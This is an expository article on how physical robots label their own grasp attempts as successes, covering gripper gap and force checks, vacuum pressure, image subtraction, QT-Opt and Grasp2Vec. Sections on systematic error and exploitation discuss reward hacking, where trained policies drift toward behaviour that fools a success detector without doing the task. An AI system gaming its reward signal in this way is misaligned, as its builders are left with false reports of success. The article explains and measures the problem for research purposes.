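# How physical robots detect their own success, and how that detection fails

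## Why a physical robot has to sense its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After the machine acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more frequent. Researchers have used this method to teach robot arms to grasp objects and open doors, and legged robots to walk. In a video game, the reward is the score on the screen. A robot arm at a workbench has no such score, so its builders have to construct a reward from whatever its sensors measure, and sometimes that reward does not match what happened.

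When a robot arm reaches into a bin, closes its two-fingered gripper and lifts, it either picks up an object or does not, and something has to record which. That record is the *success label*. A *success detector* is any device or program that produces these labels without a person judging each attempt. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action, such as where in the bin to move the gripper. The *reward* is the number the learning algorithm is designed to maximize. For grasping, it is usually 1 if the attempt is labeled a success and 0 if it is labeled a failure. Training on labels from the robot's own sensors is called *self-supervised*.

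Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, ran this loop at Google on between 6 and 14 arms at a time. Over two months the arms made about 800,000 attempts, and the only human work was to switch the system on and change the objects in the bins. At every step of an attempt the system stored a camera image and the position of the gripper. At the last step the gripper closed, the detector produced one label, and the system attached that label to every earlier step as well. An attempt of ten steps became ten training examples with one shared verdict, so one wrong verdict became ten wrong examples. From these examples a neural network learned to predict whether a given gripper movement would end in a successful grasp, and the arm followed the movements with the best predictions. (Strictly, this is a prediction problem. As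 the paper points out, it matches a standard form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 or 0, when each attempt contains a single decision.)

### Simulator state and sensor readings

In a simulator, the success detector can be a single line of code. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, sets the task of lifting a cube at least 2 centimetres off a table. The cube is 4 centimetres tall, so its centre starts 2 centimetres above the table top, and the line checks whether the centre has risen above 4. A newer example, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, counts a success when the cube is within 2.5 centimetres of a goal point and the arm has stopped moving. Both checks work because the cube's position is a variable in the computer's memory, which the program sets at the start and the physics engine updates at every step.

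A simulated check can still describe the task poorly. The SAPIEN line doesn't require the gripper to be holding the cube, so a cube knocked into the air would pass. But the fault would be in the programmer's rule, and the height itself would be correct.

A physical robot has no such variable. It typically has camera images and the angles of its own joints, neither of which gives the position of an object directly. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and describes getting a reward from such readings as exceptionally difficult for all but the simplest tasks. According to a programmer's comment in the ManiSkill file, some people working with real robots infer a grasp from whether the gripper can close fully.

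In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019), the designer wants a reward $r(s)$ that depends on the true state of the world, $s$, but can only compute a stand-in, $\hat{r}(o)$, from the sensor readings, $o$. Two states that differ in the one respect that matters can produce nearly the same $o$. For example, if a robot measures only the distance between its fingers, it gets nearly the same reading when they close on a sheet of paper as when they close on nothing.

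Lin and colleagues give two reasons why it is not enough to train a policy entirely in simulation and then move it to the robot, as many groups do. First, an accurate simulator is often very hard to build, especially when it differs from reality in ways nobody has identified. Second, a reward that needs simulator state is unavailable once the robot is deployed, so the robot cannot keep improving there.

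The other obvious answer is to have a person press a button. People still do this, and it is reasonable for modest amounts of data. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a system that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes with people providing reward feedback, corrections and resets. But judging 800,000 attempts at five seconds each would take about 1,100 hours. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020), a review of robot projects mostly at Google, says that most experiments until then had one operator closely watching one robot, and that adding operators for several robots or for running day and night is impractical. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a single training run involved tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, and the user was asked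 to judge between 25 and 75 of them.

In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) also wanted to avoid human labelling, but they were concerned with labels that mark where an object in a photograph can be grasped. A cup can be held in many places and people tend to mark the handle, so the learner can infer very little from an unmarked spot. People can much more easily judge whether a grasp has just worked, and the main obstacle there is the number of judgements needed.

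### Three ways around the problem

Ibarz and colleagues list three ways in which their own projects avoided the difficulty.

The most direct way for a robot to measure its success is through sensors added to the environment. For a door-opening task, researchers measured the angles of the door and its handle with an inertial measurement unit, a small device that senses rotation and acceleration. For a walking robot, they measured speed with a motion capture system. Lin and colleagues add scales under the objects and a second robot arm that holds the object throughout, so that its position can be calculated from the arm's joint angles. Singh and colleagues mention thermal cameras for tracking liquids. Of the methods available on hardware, added sensors come closest to reading a variable in a simulator, but somebody has to design and install them again for each new task. Rope and cloth are harder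 still, because every part can move separately and would need its own sensor. It is also hard to see how to attach a sensor to food.

A robot can also judge success with a simple heuristic, a rule of thumb applied to readings it already has. An encoder in the gripper measures how far the fingers closed, and if they stopped early, something is probably between them. *Image subtraction* compares two pictures of the scene pixel by pixel to detect changes, such as an object missing from the bin. These rules use very few resources per attempt, which made the large grasping projects possible. But each rule suits only a narrow range of tasks, and the gap between the fingers can't show whether a towel is folded.

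The third way is to specify the goal through a learned model. In the version Ibarz and colleagues list, a network is trained without any reward to predict future camera images from current images and planned movements. A person then supplies a picture of the desired result, and the robot searches for movements whose predicted outcome is close to it. Ibarz and colleagues treat learning the reward function itself as a separate and still unsolved line of work, in which a model learns what counts as success from demonstrations, human annotations or human preferences. Success detectors trained on camera images belong to this second group. In both approaches the robot relies on a trained model to judge success, so errors in the model become errors in the robot's judgment. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that none of the three ways necessarily extends to every task one might want a robot to learn.

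### Random error, systematic error and exploitation

All of these detectors misjudge some attempts. A *false positive* is a failed attempt labeled a success, and a *false negative* is a successful attempt labeled a failure. *RoboReward* (2026) shows both in the output of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model that scored attempts by a real robot on a five-point scale. The model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. It gave a 2 to an attempt in which the robot pulled a drawer open.

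What an error depends on matters as much as its direction. Let $x$ stand for everything about an attempt that might affect the detector, including the object, the grip, the path of the arm, and the light in the room. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the detector passes a failed attempt of kind $x$, and $b(x)$ the probability that it rejects a successful one.

*Random labelling error* is the case where $a$ and $b$ are the same for every $x$. If a policy truly succeeds in a share $S$ of its attempts, the share labelled as successes is

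$$S(1-b) + (1-S)a = a + (1-a-b)S.$$

As long as $a+b<1$, this rises if and only if $S$ rises. With $a=0.05$ and $b=0.10$, a policy that truly succeeds 20% of the time scores 22%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 73%. The scores are inaccurate, but the better policy still scores higher. Noise of this kind can slow learning badly or even stop it, but it cannot make one way of failing score higher than another, except by chance.

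*Systematic error* occurs when $a$ or $b$ varies with $x$, so that mistakes are concentrated on certain objects or motions. Levine and colleagues counted a grasp as successful if the fingers stayed more than 1 centimetre apart, and found that this test often missed successful grasps of thin objects. More data will not average out these false negatives, because they are tied to a kind of object. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction more generally. According to the paper, most reinforcement learning methods allow for a noisy reward, but the problem is harder when the observed reward is a biased estimate of the true one. The observed reward in state $s$ is written as $\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$, where $\dot{R}$ is the true reward and $C_s$ is a distortion that can differ from state to state. In the paper's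 invented example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads maximum whenever the robot stands there.

A detector error becomes *exploitation*, also called reward hacking, when training shifts the robot's policy towards behaviour that earns reward without doing the task. Singh and colleagues describe how this happens with a learned detector. The policy reaches states unlike any in the detector's training data, and the detector wrongly classifies them as successes. They attribute the problem to these false positives, because training pushes the policy towards the states that the detector scores highly.

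The same flaw in a detector can matter a great deal early in training and hardly at all later. In the numbers above, a poor policy whose real attempts succeed 20% of the time is rewarded on 22% of them. If some useless motion passes the detector half the time, it earns more than twice as much reward as a real attempt, and an algorithm that follows observed reward will favour that motion if it ever finds it. If the policy improves until real attempts are rewarded 73% of the time, the useless motion no longer has an advantage.

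Many systematic errors give a policy nothing to exploit. The thin-object error may push a policy towards thicker objects, but picking up a thick object is still a real grasp. Other errors depend on conditions the robot can't control. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights in their laboratory switched off automatically for part of the night, which left very dark images in the data. A camera-based detector might well make mistakes until morning, but the robot's movements don't affect the lights.

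A mislabelled attempt is therefore an exploit only if a policy has learned from the detector's labels to make such attempts. Pinto and Gupta began with 40,287 attempts at randomly chosen positions and angles, and a force sensor in the gripper labelled 3,245 of them successes. Some of those labels may be wrong, but none of the attempts can be an exploit, because no policy had yet learned from the labels. Similarly, the monkey above the towel is good evidence that the detector makes a certain mistake, but it doesn't show whether any robot has learned to hover.

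Showing that a robot exploits its success detector requires comparing the detector's labels with the truth, preferably at several points in training. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of video-language models as the only source of reward, compares perceived success with true success. High perceived and low true success counts as reward hacking. When both are low, the reward was probably too weak to learn from. This test is useful, but a sufficiently bad detector would also produce high perceived and low true success for an untrained robot. Exploitation is clear when false successes, and the behaviour that produces them, become more common as training goes on.

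The robot cannot make this comparison from its own labels. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where the true reward and the distortion could be anything. In the worst case, every policy then falls short of the best possible one by at least half as much as the worst policy does. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the distortion changes to keep the sensor readings the same. The robot therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. Real detectors are much better than this, because the gap between a gripper's fingers is related to whether it is holding an object, but that knowledge comes from the people who built the gripper. To get any positive results, Everitt and colleagues have to limit how many states can give a false reward. They also allow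 for some states that the designers have made sure are sound, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory.

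## Finger position, grip force and suction readings

The gripper's encoder gives a nearly free test of whether a grasp worked, because most electric grippers already need one to position their fingers. The robot commands the fingers to close completely and then raises its arm. The program reads the remaining gap $g$, compares it with a threshold $\tau$, and writes the label

$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g > \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } g \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

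In the Google project, Levine and colleagues set $\tau$ at 1 centimetre. Suppose a robot firmly holds three objects, one per attempt, measuring 0.4, 1.2 and 5 centimetres between the fingers. The rule labels the first attempt a failure and the other two successes. Only the width across the grip matters, so a 15-centimetre pen counts as a thin object. A sponge 1.2 centimetres thick might also fail, since the fingers can squeeze it below the threshold. To catch the thin objects that the check missed, the team added a drop test, which compares camera images from before and after the robot releases whatever it holds.

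A lower threshold would detect the thin objects, but smaller measurement errors could then make an empty grasp pass. The reading is $g = w + e$, where $w$ is the true gap and $e$ is the measurement error. When the gripper is empty and fully closed, $w = 0$, so the grasp passes only if $e$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. With a threshold of 1 centimetre, the encoder would have to read more than a centimetre too high. With a threshold of 0.3 centimetres, the 0.4-centimetre object would pass, but so would every empty grasp on a gripper that reads 0.35 centimetres too high.

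Commercial grippers use variants of the same rule. Robotiq makes grippers that infer contact without touch sensors, by signalling an object if the fingers stop short of the position the program requested. This fails when the requested position matches the object's width, because the fingers then arrive without resistance. Robotiq advises requesting a position well past the expected width. It also warns that objects under 2 millimetres are hard to detect even when the fingers are told to close fully.

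In its gripper interface, the robot-software company Intrinsic gives a similar warning about very thin objects and suggests counting an object as detected if the fingers reached the desired position. But empty fingers reach that position too, so this replaces a false negative with a possible false positive.

If the object's width $W$ is known in advance, the program can also reject gaps that are too large. Franka Robotics' *franka_gripper*, the software for a widely used robot hand, counts a grasp as successful when

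$$W - \epsilon_{\text{inner}} < g < W + \epsilon_{\text{outer}}.$$

ROS's *Class Gripper*, a reference page for the hand's programming interface, gives default tolerances of 0.5 centimetres on each side. For the 5-centimetre object, the gap between the fingers must therefore be between 4.5 and 5.5 centimetres, which rules out fingers stuck on something 2 centimetres wide. For the 0.4-centimetre object, the lower limit is minus 0.1 centimetres, so a fully closed, empty hand passes. The programmer has to tighten the tolerance for thin objects, and the rule is little help with a bin of unfamiliar objects.

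### Labels from grip force

A gripper can also measure how hard its fingers are pressing. Pinto and Gupta used this signal on Baxter, a two-armed research robot, in 50,567 attempts over 700 hours, with 150 objects in the training set. The program labelled each attempt after the robot had raised the object 20 centimetres. The share of attempts labelled successful rose from 8% for random grasps to 38% once a network trained on those attempts guided the choice of grasp.

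A threshold suits only the hardware it was set for. Baxter's gripper fingers, for example, stopped 37 millimetres apart when fully closed, so a test that required a gap of more than 1 centimetre would have passed every attempt, including the empty ones. The fingers also could not squeeze anything thinner than 37 millimetres, so a failure label on a thin object would usually have been correct.

A force reading can also be ambiguous, because two fingertips meet resistance when they press against each other as well as when they grip an object. Baxter did not have this problem because its fingers stopped before they touched. On a gripper whose fingers do touch, the program needs the position as well as the force to tell an object from the opposite finger.

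*Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (Berscheid, Rühr and Kröger, 2019) describes a single arm trained on 23,000 grasp attempts in about 60 hours. The labels came from a force-feedback sensor in the gripper. The arm lowered the gripper into a storage bin and backed off a few millimetres if its joints sensed a collision. The fingers then closed with a preset force, and the arm lifted the object and carried it towards a second bin. The gripper squeezed less hard in training than it would in use, to favour grasps near the object's centre of mass. In effect, this made the test stricter, because a poorly placed grip was more likely to fail before it was rewarded.

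The team also tried to limit the damage from faulty labels, such as those caused by moving objects. They trained the network once on all attempts, compared its predicted success probability $\psi_i$ for each attempt with the recorded label $r_i$, and trained it again with weights

$$w_i = \frac{N\left(1-|r_i-\psi_i|\right)}{\sum_j \left(1-|r_j-\psi_j|\right)},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts. A success label on a grasp that the network rated at 0.9 counts nine times as much as one on a grasp rated at 0.1. With this reweighting, the success rate at removing 10 objects from a bin of 20 went from 95.2% (±2.8) to 96.6% (±1.0), so the improvement is within the measurement uncertainty. The method should work best on isolated mistakes. If the sensor mislabels the same kind of grasp every time, the network learns to predict the wrong label, and the weights leave the error in place.

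Researchers have continued to use gripper feedback to determine whether a grasp succeeded. In *Generating Future Observations to Estimate Grasp Success in Cluttered Environments* (2024), Gomes, Mou and colleagues used it to label 24,364 random grasps in 96 hours.

### How a failed grasp can pass

Gap and force checks both detect resistance, which can come from things other than a held object, such as the rim of the bin. Robotiq says its detection counts any obstruction as an object. Berscheid and colleagues report that their gripper collided with the storage bins more often than in comparable experiments, so contact with a bin is realistic. Neither source reports a false success label from such contact, however, so that possibility is inferred only from how the checks work.

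The evidence is better for objects that block the fingers but don't rise with them. *GP-net* (2022), a study of a system that proposes grasps, reports failures in which the object or the gripper itself kept the gripper from closing fully, and the gripper then lost the object during the lift. Measuring the gap between the fingers before the lift would have produced a false positive, although the study documents the physical failure and not a wrong label. An object wedged in a corner could cause the same error if the fingers gripped it and the arm failed to rise. Levine and colleagues used bins with sloped sides to keep objects from wedging.

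Debris on a fingertip could hold the fingers apart on every attempt, though this too is an inference from the mechanism. A crumb 3 millimetres thick would not affect a test with a 1-centimetre threshold, but it could make an empty gripper register a grasp if the gripper were set up to detect 2-millimetre objects.

A drifting encoder would have a similar effect. The sources document inaccurate width readings, but no case in which slow drift produced false successes. The ROS page tells users to recalibrate the hand after changing its fingers, because the software must re-estimate the maximum width. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) describes a competition entry in which the opening of one gripper could not be measured precisely enough to use, because its materials were too flexible and its 3D-printed parts varied too much. The team checked that gripper with a camera. On Robotiq's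 user forum, Etienne_Samson warned a user with oversized custom fingertips that bending in the fingertips would make object detection less reliable.

A policy chooses where to close the gripper, so it could in principle learn to grip the rim of a bin and have that counted as a successful grasp, but it has much less influence over errors from a miscalibrated encoder.

### The timing of the reading

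Many of these false positives disappear if the program reads the width later. The O2AS team's general-purpose gripper lifted out of the bin and tried to close again before the program read the width. By then, a bin wall or jammed object was no longer between the fingers, so they could close. Debris and encoder errors still cause false positives because they remain when the gripper moves away from the bin.

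Waiting also gives a loose object time to fall. *High precision grasp pose detection in dense clutter* (2016) reports 138 attempts with fixed depth sensors and 288 with a sensor on the robot's wrist. Two objects in each set dropped out after an initially successful grasp, a total of 4 in 426 attempts, or about 1%. A check made immediately after the fingers closed would probably have recorded all four as successes. The rate will vary with the gripper. Levine and colleagues' gripper adapted to odd shapes, but its loose grip was prone to slipping.

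No single reading rules out a later slip. Pinto and Gupta describe a toy gun that slid out of the gripper after a "successful" grasp (their quotation marks). A success label recorded after a 20-centimetre lift shows that the object stayed in the gripper for that distance. If the task is to deliver the object to another bin, the program should read the sensor again on arrival.

Finger wear is a slower change. Ibarz and colleagues found that the best policy from Levine's grasping project lost 5% of its performance within as few as 800 grasps on one robot as the fingers degraded. That drop was in the policy's ability to grasp and isn't evidence of errors in its labels, but the geometry of the gripper means that wear could cause those too. If each fingertip lost 1.5 millimetres of padding and nobody recalibrated the gripper, the fingers would close 3 millimetres further around the 1.2-centimetre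 object, which would then read as 0.9 centimetres and fail the test.

### Vacuum pressure

A robot with a suction gripper can use air pressure to check whether it is holding an object. *Dex-Net 3.0* (2017) explains that a vacuum generator creates a pressure difference that forces the object into the cup. Air entering through a gap at the rim reduces that difference and can make the grasp fail. The O2AS team measured the pressure in its suction tool's tube, which falls significantly when an object blocks the cup. Unlike a finger gap, this signal doesn't depend directly on the object's thickness.

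Zou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, give a detailed account of the signal. They attached an inexpensive pressure sensor to a side branch of the air line, where it produces a voltage $v$ that falls as the vacuum strengthens. A small controller sorts the voltage into three states:

$$c = \begin{cases} \text{sealed} & v < 0.01\text{ V} \\ \text{leaking} & 0.01 \le v < 0.22\text{ V} \\ \text{open} & v \ge 0.22\text{ V}. \end{cases}$$

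When the suction cup is sealed, no air flows and the pressure reaches the pump's limit. When the pump is running without a good seal, air flows in and the pressure settles between that limit and room pressure. When the line is open to the atmosphere, the sensor reads room pressure. Only the sealed state counts as holding an object. The same pressure thresholds worked for all the objects in the study, but a different pump or cup would need new ones.

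In two recorded grasps, the suction cup leaked for 4.9 and 6.5 seconds before another try produced a seal. A program that treated any drop in pressure as success would have wrongly reported success during that time. The strict threshold could instead label a successful grasp a failure, since a slightly leaking cup might still hold a light object.

In principle, a suction sensor could also detect a strong vacuum when the cup isn't holding the target. A cup pressed against a smooth bin floor could seal without touching the target, and a blockage between the cup and the sensor could produce a strong vacuum with no object at all. These possibilities follow from how the sensor works, but Zou and colleagues do not report observing them. Lifting the cup would break a seal with the floor, but the false reading from a blockage would persist.

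A pressure reading shows whether a suction cup has sealed, which the suction command does not. In the systems that Zou and colleagues used for comparison, the policy's only information about the cup was the last command, which still indicated suction after a missed grasp, as if the robot held a block. Their own policy receives the measured state. If four consecutive readings show no seal while suction is on, which takes about 0.13 seconds, the robot abandons its current sequence of movements and plans again from a new image. This applies both to grasps that never seal and to seals that break while the robot carries the block.

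Even an accurate pressure reading covers only part of a pick. *An analysis of sensor selection for fruit picking with suction-based grippers* (2026) describes vacuum sensors as effective at detecting leaks and partial attachment, but concludes from earlier work that no single type of sensor reliably catches every kind of failure. In *Learning from Successes and Failures to Grasp Objects with a Vacuum Gripper*, Monorchio, Evangelista and colleagues trained a network on more than 4,000 attempts with 30 household objects, using the gripper's vacuum sensor to label the attempts. The final tests required the robot to raise the object 30 centimetres, and it succeeded on 61 of 100 attempts with familiar objects and 34 of 100 with new ones. A cup that sealed on an object and lost it halfway up would fail that test, but it could have earned a success label in training if the program read the sensor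 before the fall.

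## Images taken before and after a grasp

A camera can check a grasp without any reading from the gripper. In the drop test that Levine and colleagues added to their finger check, the robot lifts its closed gripper and moves the arm out of the camera's view, and the camera photographs the bin. The robot then opens the gripper to drop whatever it holds, and the camera takes a second photograph. A program subtracts one picture from the other. If the gripper held an object, the object appears in the bin only in the second picture, so some pixels differ. If the gripper was empty, the two pictures are usually identical, according to Levine and colleagues.

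In the drop test, both photographs come after the grasp attempt, so the release should be the only event between them. If the first photograph came before the attempt, the two would also differ whenever the gripper pushed objects around without picking anything up.

Let $I_1(p)$ and $I_2(p)$ be the brightness of pixel $p$ in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 255. A simple version of the test counts the pixels that changed by more than $t$ and passes the grasp if there are more than $n$ of them:

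$$D = \#\{\,p : |I_1(p)-I_2(p)| > t\,\}, \qquad \ell = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D > n \\ 0 & \text{if } D \le n. \end{cases}$$

(The Google papers mention only a threshold on the difference, so this two-part rule is one way of filling in the detail.)

Suppose the camera has 640 by 512 pixels, each covering one square millimetre of the bin, and electronic noise pushes 0.1% of them past $t$ even when nothing moves. That is about 330 pixels, so $n$ might be set to 500. Removing a box of 5 by 10 centimetres changes about 5,000 pixels, so the program records a success, but removing a die 1 centimetre across changes only about 100, and it records a failure. With $n$ lowered to 50, the program would detect the die, but it would also record every empty grasp as a success. Raising $t$ excludes more of the noise and allows a lower $n$, but a grey object on a grey bin floor may not differ enough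 to count.

The finger check and the drop test fail on different objects, so it made sense to combine them. A sheet of paper barely parts the fingers, but it can cover hundreds of square centimetres of the bin. Levine and colleagues' final tests included sticky notes, which are nearly as hard for a finger check to detect. Their description implies that a grasp counted as a success if it passed either check. If the finger check missed 20% of real successes and the drop test independently missed 5%, the pair would miss only 1%. However, two checks that each passed 1% of failed grasps would together pass about 2%.

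The two checks are not fully independent, because a small bead is narrow between the fingers and also covers few pixels. The drop test also requires the robot to let go of the object, so the test suits practice in a bin much better than a job that requires moving the object elsewhere.

### QT-Opt and its 28 recorded failures

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used image subtraction to reward a much more capable grasping policy. Seven robot arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, totaling about 800 robot hours. The training set had about 1,000 objects, which people changed every four hours during business hours. They left the robots unattended at night and on weekends.

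An attempt lasted up to 20 steps. At each step the policy received a camera image, the height of the gripper and whether it was open or closed. The policy then chose a movement, and could also open or close the gripper or end the attempt. The reward at the end was 1 or 0, depending on the drop test, and each earlier step had a reward of -0.05 to encourage quick grasps.

A neural network learned to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy chose the action with the highest estimate. The training target for each step was

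$$r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A label at the end of an attempt therefore reaches the earlier steps indirectly, through the estimates for the steps in between, and counts for a tenth less with each step back. In Levine and colleagues' project every step received the full label.

A simple scripted program that succeeded 15–30% of the time collected the first data. The learned policy took over once it succeeded half the time. Trained only on the stored attempts, the policy grasped unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. After about 28,000 more attempts with the latest version of the policy, its success rate rose to 96%. Levine and colleagues' method reached 78% in the same test.

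Accounts differ on what determined the reward. Ibarz and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, later wrote that QT-Opt used gripper encoder values as well as images. The QT-Opt paper describes only image subtraction for the reward, but it mentions the gripper's status in a rule that ended attempts in early experiments, which may explain the difference.

Kalashnikov and colleagues then did something unusually useful, which was to look at what their detector had called failures. They examined 28 recorded failures of the 96% policy and found that 3 were real successes that image subtraction had misjudged. The paper doesn't say outright that the 28 came from its main test, in which seven robots made 102 attempts each, but the numbers fit. Out of $7 \times 102 = 714$ attempts, the recorded and corrected success rates would be

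$$\frac{714-28}{714} = 96.1\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{714-28+3}{714} = 96.5\%.$$

This correction could only raise the score, because reviewing recorded failures can reveal only false negatives. Any false positives are among the 686 recorded successes, and the paper reports no review of those. If 10 of the 686 had been empty grasps, the true success rate would have been 95.1%.

In a second experiment, one robot had 30 attempts per trial to clear a bin of 28 objects, placing each object it grasped in a spare basket. It emptied the bin in two of five trials and succeeded on 76% of attempts overall. A policy that had mostly learned to fool the camera would have left the bin full, but the test is too coarse to rule out a false positive rate of a few percent.

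Kalashnikov and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can train a very good policy even when the reward is slightly noisy. That seems right for the errors they found. If all 686 recorded successes were real, the detector missed 3 of 689 successful grasps, or about 0.4%. The rate during training could have been higher or lower, since the objects were different and the policy was worse for much of that time. The errors in the review were all false negatives, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if the detector often rewarded empty grasps.

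### The octopus that slipped

Many of the failures in the main test involved a soft toy octopus. The robot would lift it by a tentacle, and the camera image showed it hanging from the gripper, so the policy ended the attempt. As the arm continued to rise, the octopus slipped out and fell back into the bin. The octopus was therefore already in the bin in the first photograph of the drop test, and the second photograph looked the same, so the program recorded a failure.

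That label is correct if the task is to hold on to the octopus. But the drop test happens some time after the policy's last decision, and the last image the policy received looked like a success. The policy can only do better by learning that a grip on one tentacle tends to fail later.

Kalashnikov and colleagues had tried to reduce this mismatch by rewarding an attempt only if the gripper was above a set height when the policy ended it. A weak grip would then often fail during the lift, when the policy could still detect the failure and try again. They argue that the octopus is not a fundamental problem, because they could have required a greater height. A greater height would help with slips during the lift, but a later jolt could still shake an object loose.

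### Changes that mislead the camera

Kalashnikov and colleagues warn that image subtraction may miss small objects. This systematic error affects objects that are already hard to grasp. When the robot emptied a bin, the last objects were usually very small and often stuck in a corner. A policy that finally learned to pick one up might receive no reward for it.

The test could also produce other false negatives. A sticky object might stay on the fingers when the gripper opens, so nothing changes in the bin. A clear plastic object might change the picture too little for the test to detect.

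A false positive occurs when something other than a dropped object changes the picture. A ball might still be rolling after the grasp attempt, a leaning box might topple between the photographs, or the arm's shadow might fall across the bin in only one of them. A policy affects how the objects lie, so in principle it could learn to leave a pile that collapses between the photographs. Neither Google paper reports such behaviour.

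Changes in lighting can cause both false successes and false failures. If a lamp switches off between the two photographs, almost every pixel changes and the program records an empty grasp as a success. If the lamp stays off for hours, both photographs are dark and the differences between them shrink. An object that differs from the bin floor by 60 brightness levels in normal light might differ by only 6 in a tenth of the light. With $t = 15$, the program would miss that difference, so it would tend to record successful grasps as failures while the lamp was off.

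The second situation arose in Ibarz and colleagues' laboratory, where the ceiling lights switched off automatically at night. The researchers say the very dark images compromised the data, but they don't report whether any success labels were wrong. They recommend spot-checking the data and using it early to train models, so that problems are found before the robots have run for weeks. They also see a benefit in running robots around the clock, because training under varied lighting makes a policy more robust, but that variation makes a fixed threshold less reliable.

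### Learning which pixels belong to the object

*Self-Supervised Instance Segmentation by Grasping* (Liu, Chen and Abbeel, 2023) measured how badly subtraction copes with unrelated changes. A robot with five suction cups moved objects back and forth between two bins. It photographed the bin before and after each grasp and used suction gauges to determine whether the grasp had succeeded. The vision system's task was *segmentation*, which here means marking exactly the pixels that belonged to the removed object. This is harder than a drop test because the gripper can disturb neighbouring objects between the two pictures.

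The baseline method converted both images to greyscale, blurred them slightly, subtracted them and applied a threshold. Liu and colleagues defined the error as the number of wrongly marked pixels divided by the number of pixels in the object. Plain subtraction had an error of 396%, so for an object of 1,000 pixels it marked nearly 4,000 pixels wrongly. The causes included reflections and neighbouring objects that had shifted. A filter that discarded outlines that were in too many pieces or had no large piece reduced the error to 44.5%, but kept only about half of the grasps.

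Liu and colleagues replaced subtraction with a neural network that received both images, the difference between them and the positions of the active suction cups. The cup positions indicate roughly where the removed object was, so the network can learn to ignore changes on the other side of the bin. They trained it on only 100 grasps that people had outlined by hand. With filtering, its error was 9.05%, the fivefold reduction they report.

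| Method | Error without filter | Error with filter | Share of outlines kept by filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image subtraction | 396% | 44.5% | 50.4% |
| Network trained on 100 grasps | 22.6% | 9.05% | 29.4% |
| Network trained on 200 grasps | 14.3% | 7.63% | 63.9% |

The fivefold figure compares different sets of grasps, since the network's filter kept 29% and the filter for subtraction kept 50%. The network's advantage was even larger without filters, so this difference doesn't undermine the result. But all of these figures measure segmentation, not the accuracy of success labels. A program can outline an object poorly and still correctly detect that it left the bin. To find out how many success labels the network would get right, researchers would have to test it on failed grasps too, as they do with classifiers trained on labelled images of successes and failures.

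The experiment does show how errors in image subtraction can end up in a robot's behaviour. Liu and colleagues cut the outlined objects out of their pictures, pasted them into new scenes and used the results to train a second model, which chose where to grasp. They then ran 700 grasps with each version. The robot failed on 29.0% of attempts when the outlines came from subtraction and on 8.2% when they came from the network. (The better version also used an image generator to smooth the pasted edges, so the outlines may not explain the whole gap.)

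Most failures with subtraction happened because the robot reached for something that wasn't an object, such as a reflection in the wall of the bin or an empty patch of floor. Liu and colleagues suspect that subtraction had marked reflections as objects and the second model had learned to do the same. This was a systematic error passed on through training, not exploitation, since the second model learned by copying outlines and received no reward for grasping reflections.

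*Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) uses segmentation to produce the success label itself. A robot hand lifts an object 10 centimetres and holds it for 3 seconds. SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images, locates the object before and after the lift, and a depth image gives its height. The program records a success if the object has risen by at least 5 centimetres. Shadows and movements of nearby objects should affect the result much less than they do when one image is simply subtracted from the other, because the program measures the height of one particular object.

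This method is weakest when the hand hides the object. If SAM 3 can't find the object, the program estimates success from the difference between the fingers' commanded and actual positions, a more elaborate version of the finger check. The researchers also looked at the images taken after the lift and stored a corrected label for every attempt they kept.

### Identifying the object the robot took

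Image subtraction can show that something left the bin, but not what it was. If a person asked for a mug and the robot picked up a sponge, the grasp would still pass the drop test. This is a *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot performs the requested action on a different object from the one requested.

Jang, Devin and colleagues (2018), in *Grasp2Vec*, addressed this by subtracting learned descriptions of the pictures instead of their pixels. One neural network turns a picture of the bin into a list of numbers, $\phi_s$, and another does the same for a picture of the object in the gripper, $\phi_o$. Training adjusts both networks so that

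$$\phi_s(\text{bin before}) - \phi_s(\text{bin after}) \approx \phi_o(\text{object}).$$

For example, the numbers for a bin with a mug and a sponge, minus the numbers for a bin with only the sponge, should be close to the numbers for the mug. Training also pushes the result away from the numbers for objects from other grasps, because otherwise the networks could satisfy the equation by giving every picture the same numbers. The bin network averages over all positions in the picture, so an object that has only moved should mostly cancel out, whereas pixel subtraction would count a change at both its old and new positions.

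The networks learned from 437,000 successful grasps by real robots. To test them, Jang and colleagues subtracted one bin description from the other and searched stored pictures of held objects for the closest match. The match showed the right object 89% of the time for objects from training and 88% for new ones. They attribute the errors to the variety of real objects, which probably left the descriptions of different objects less clearly separated.

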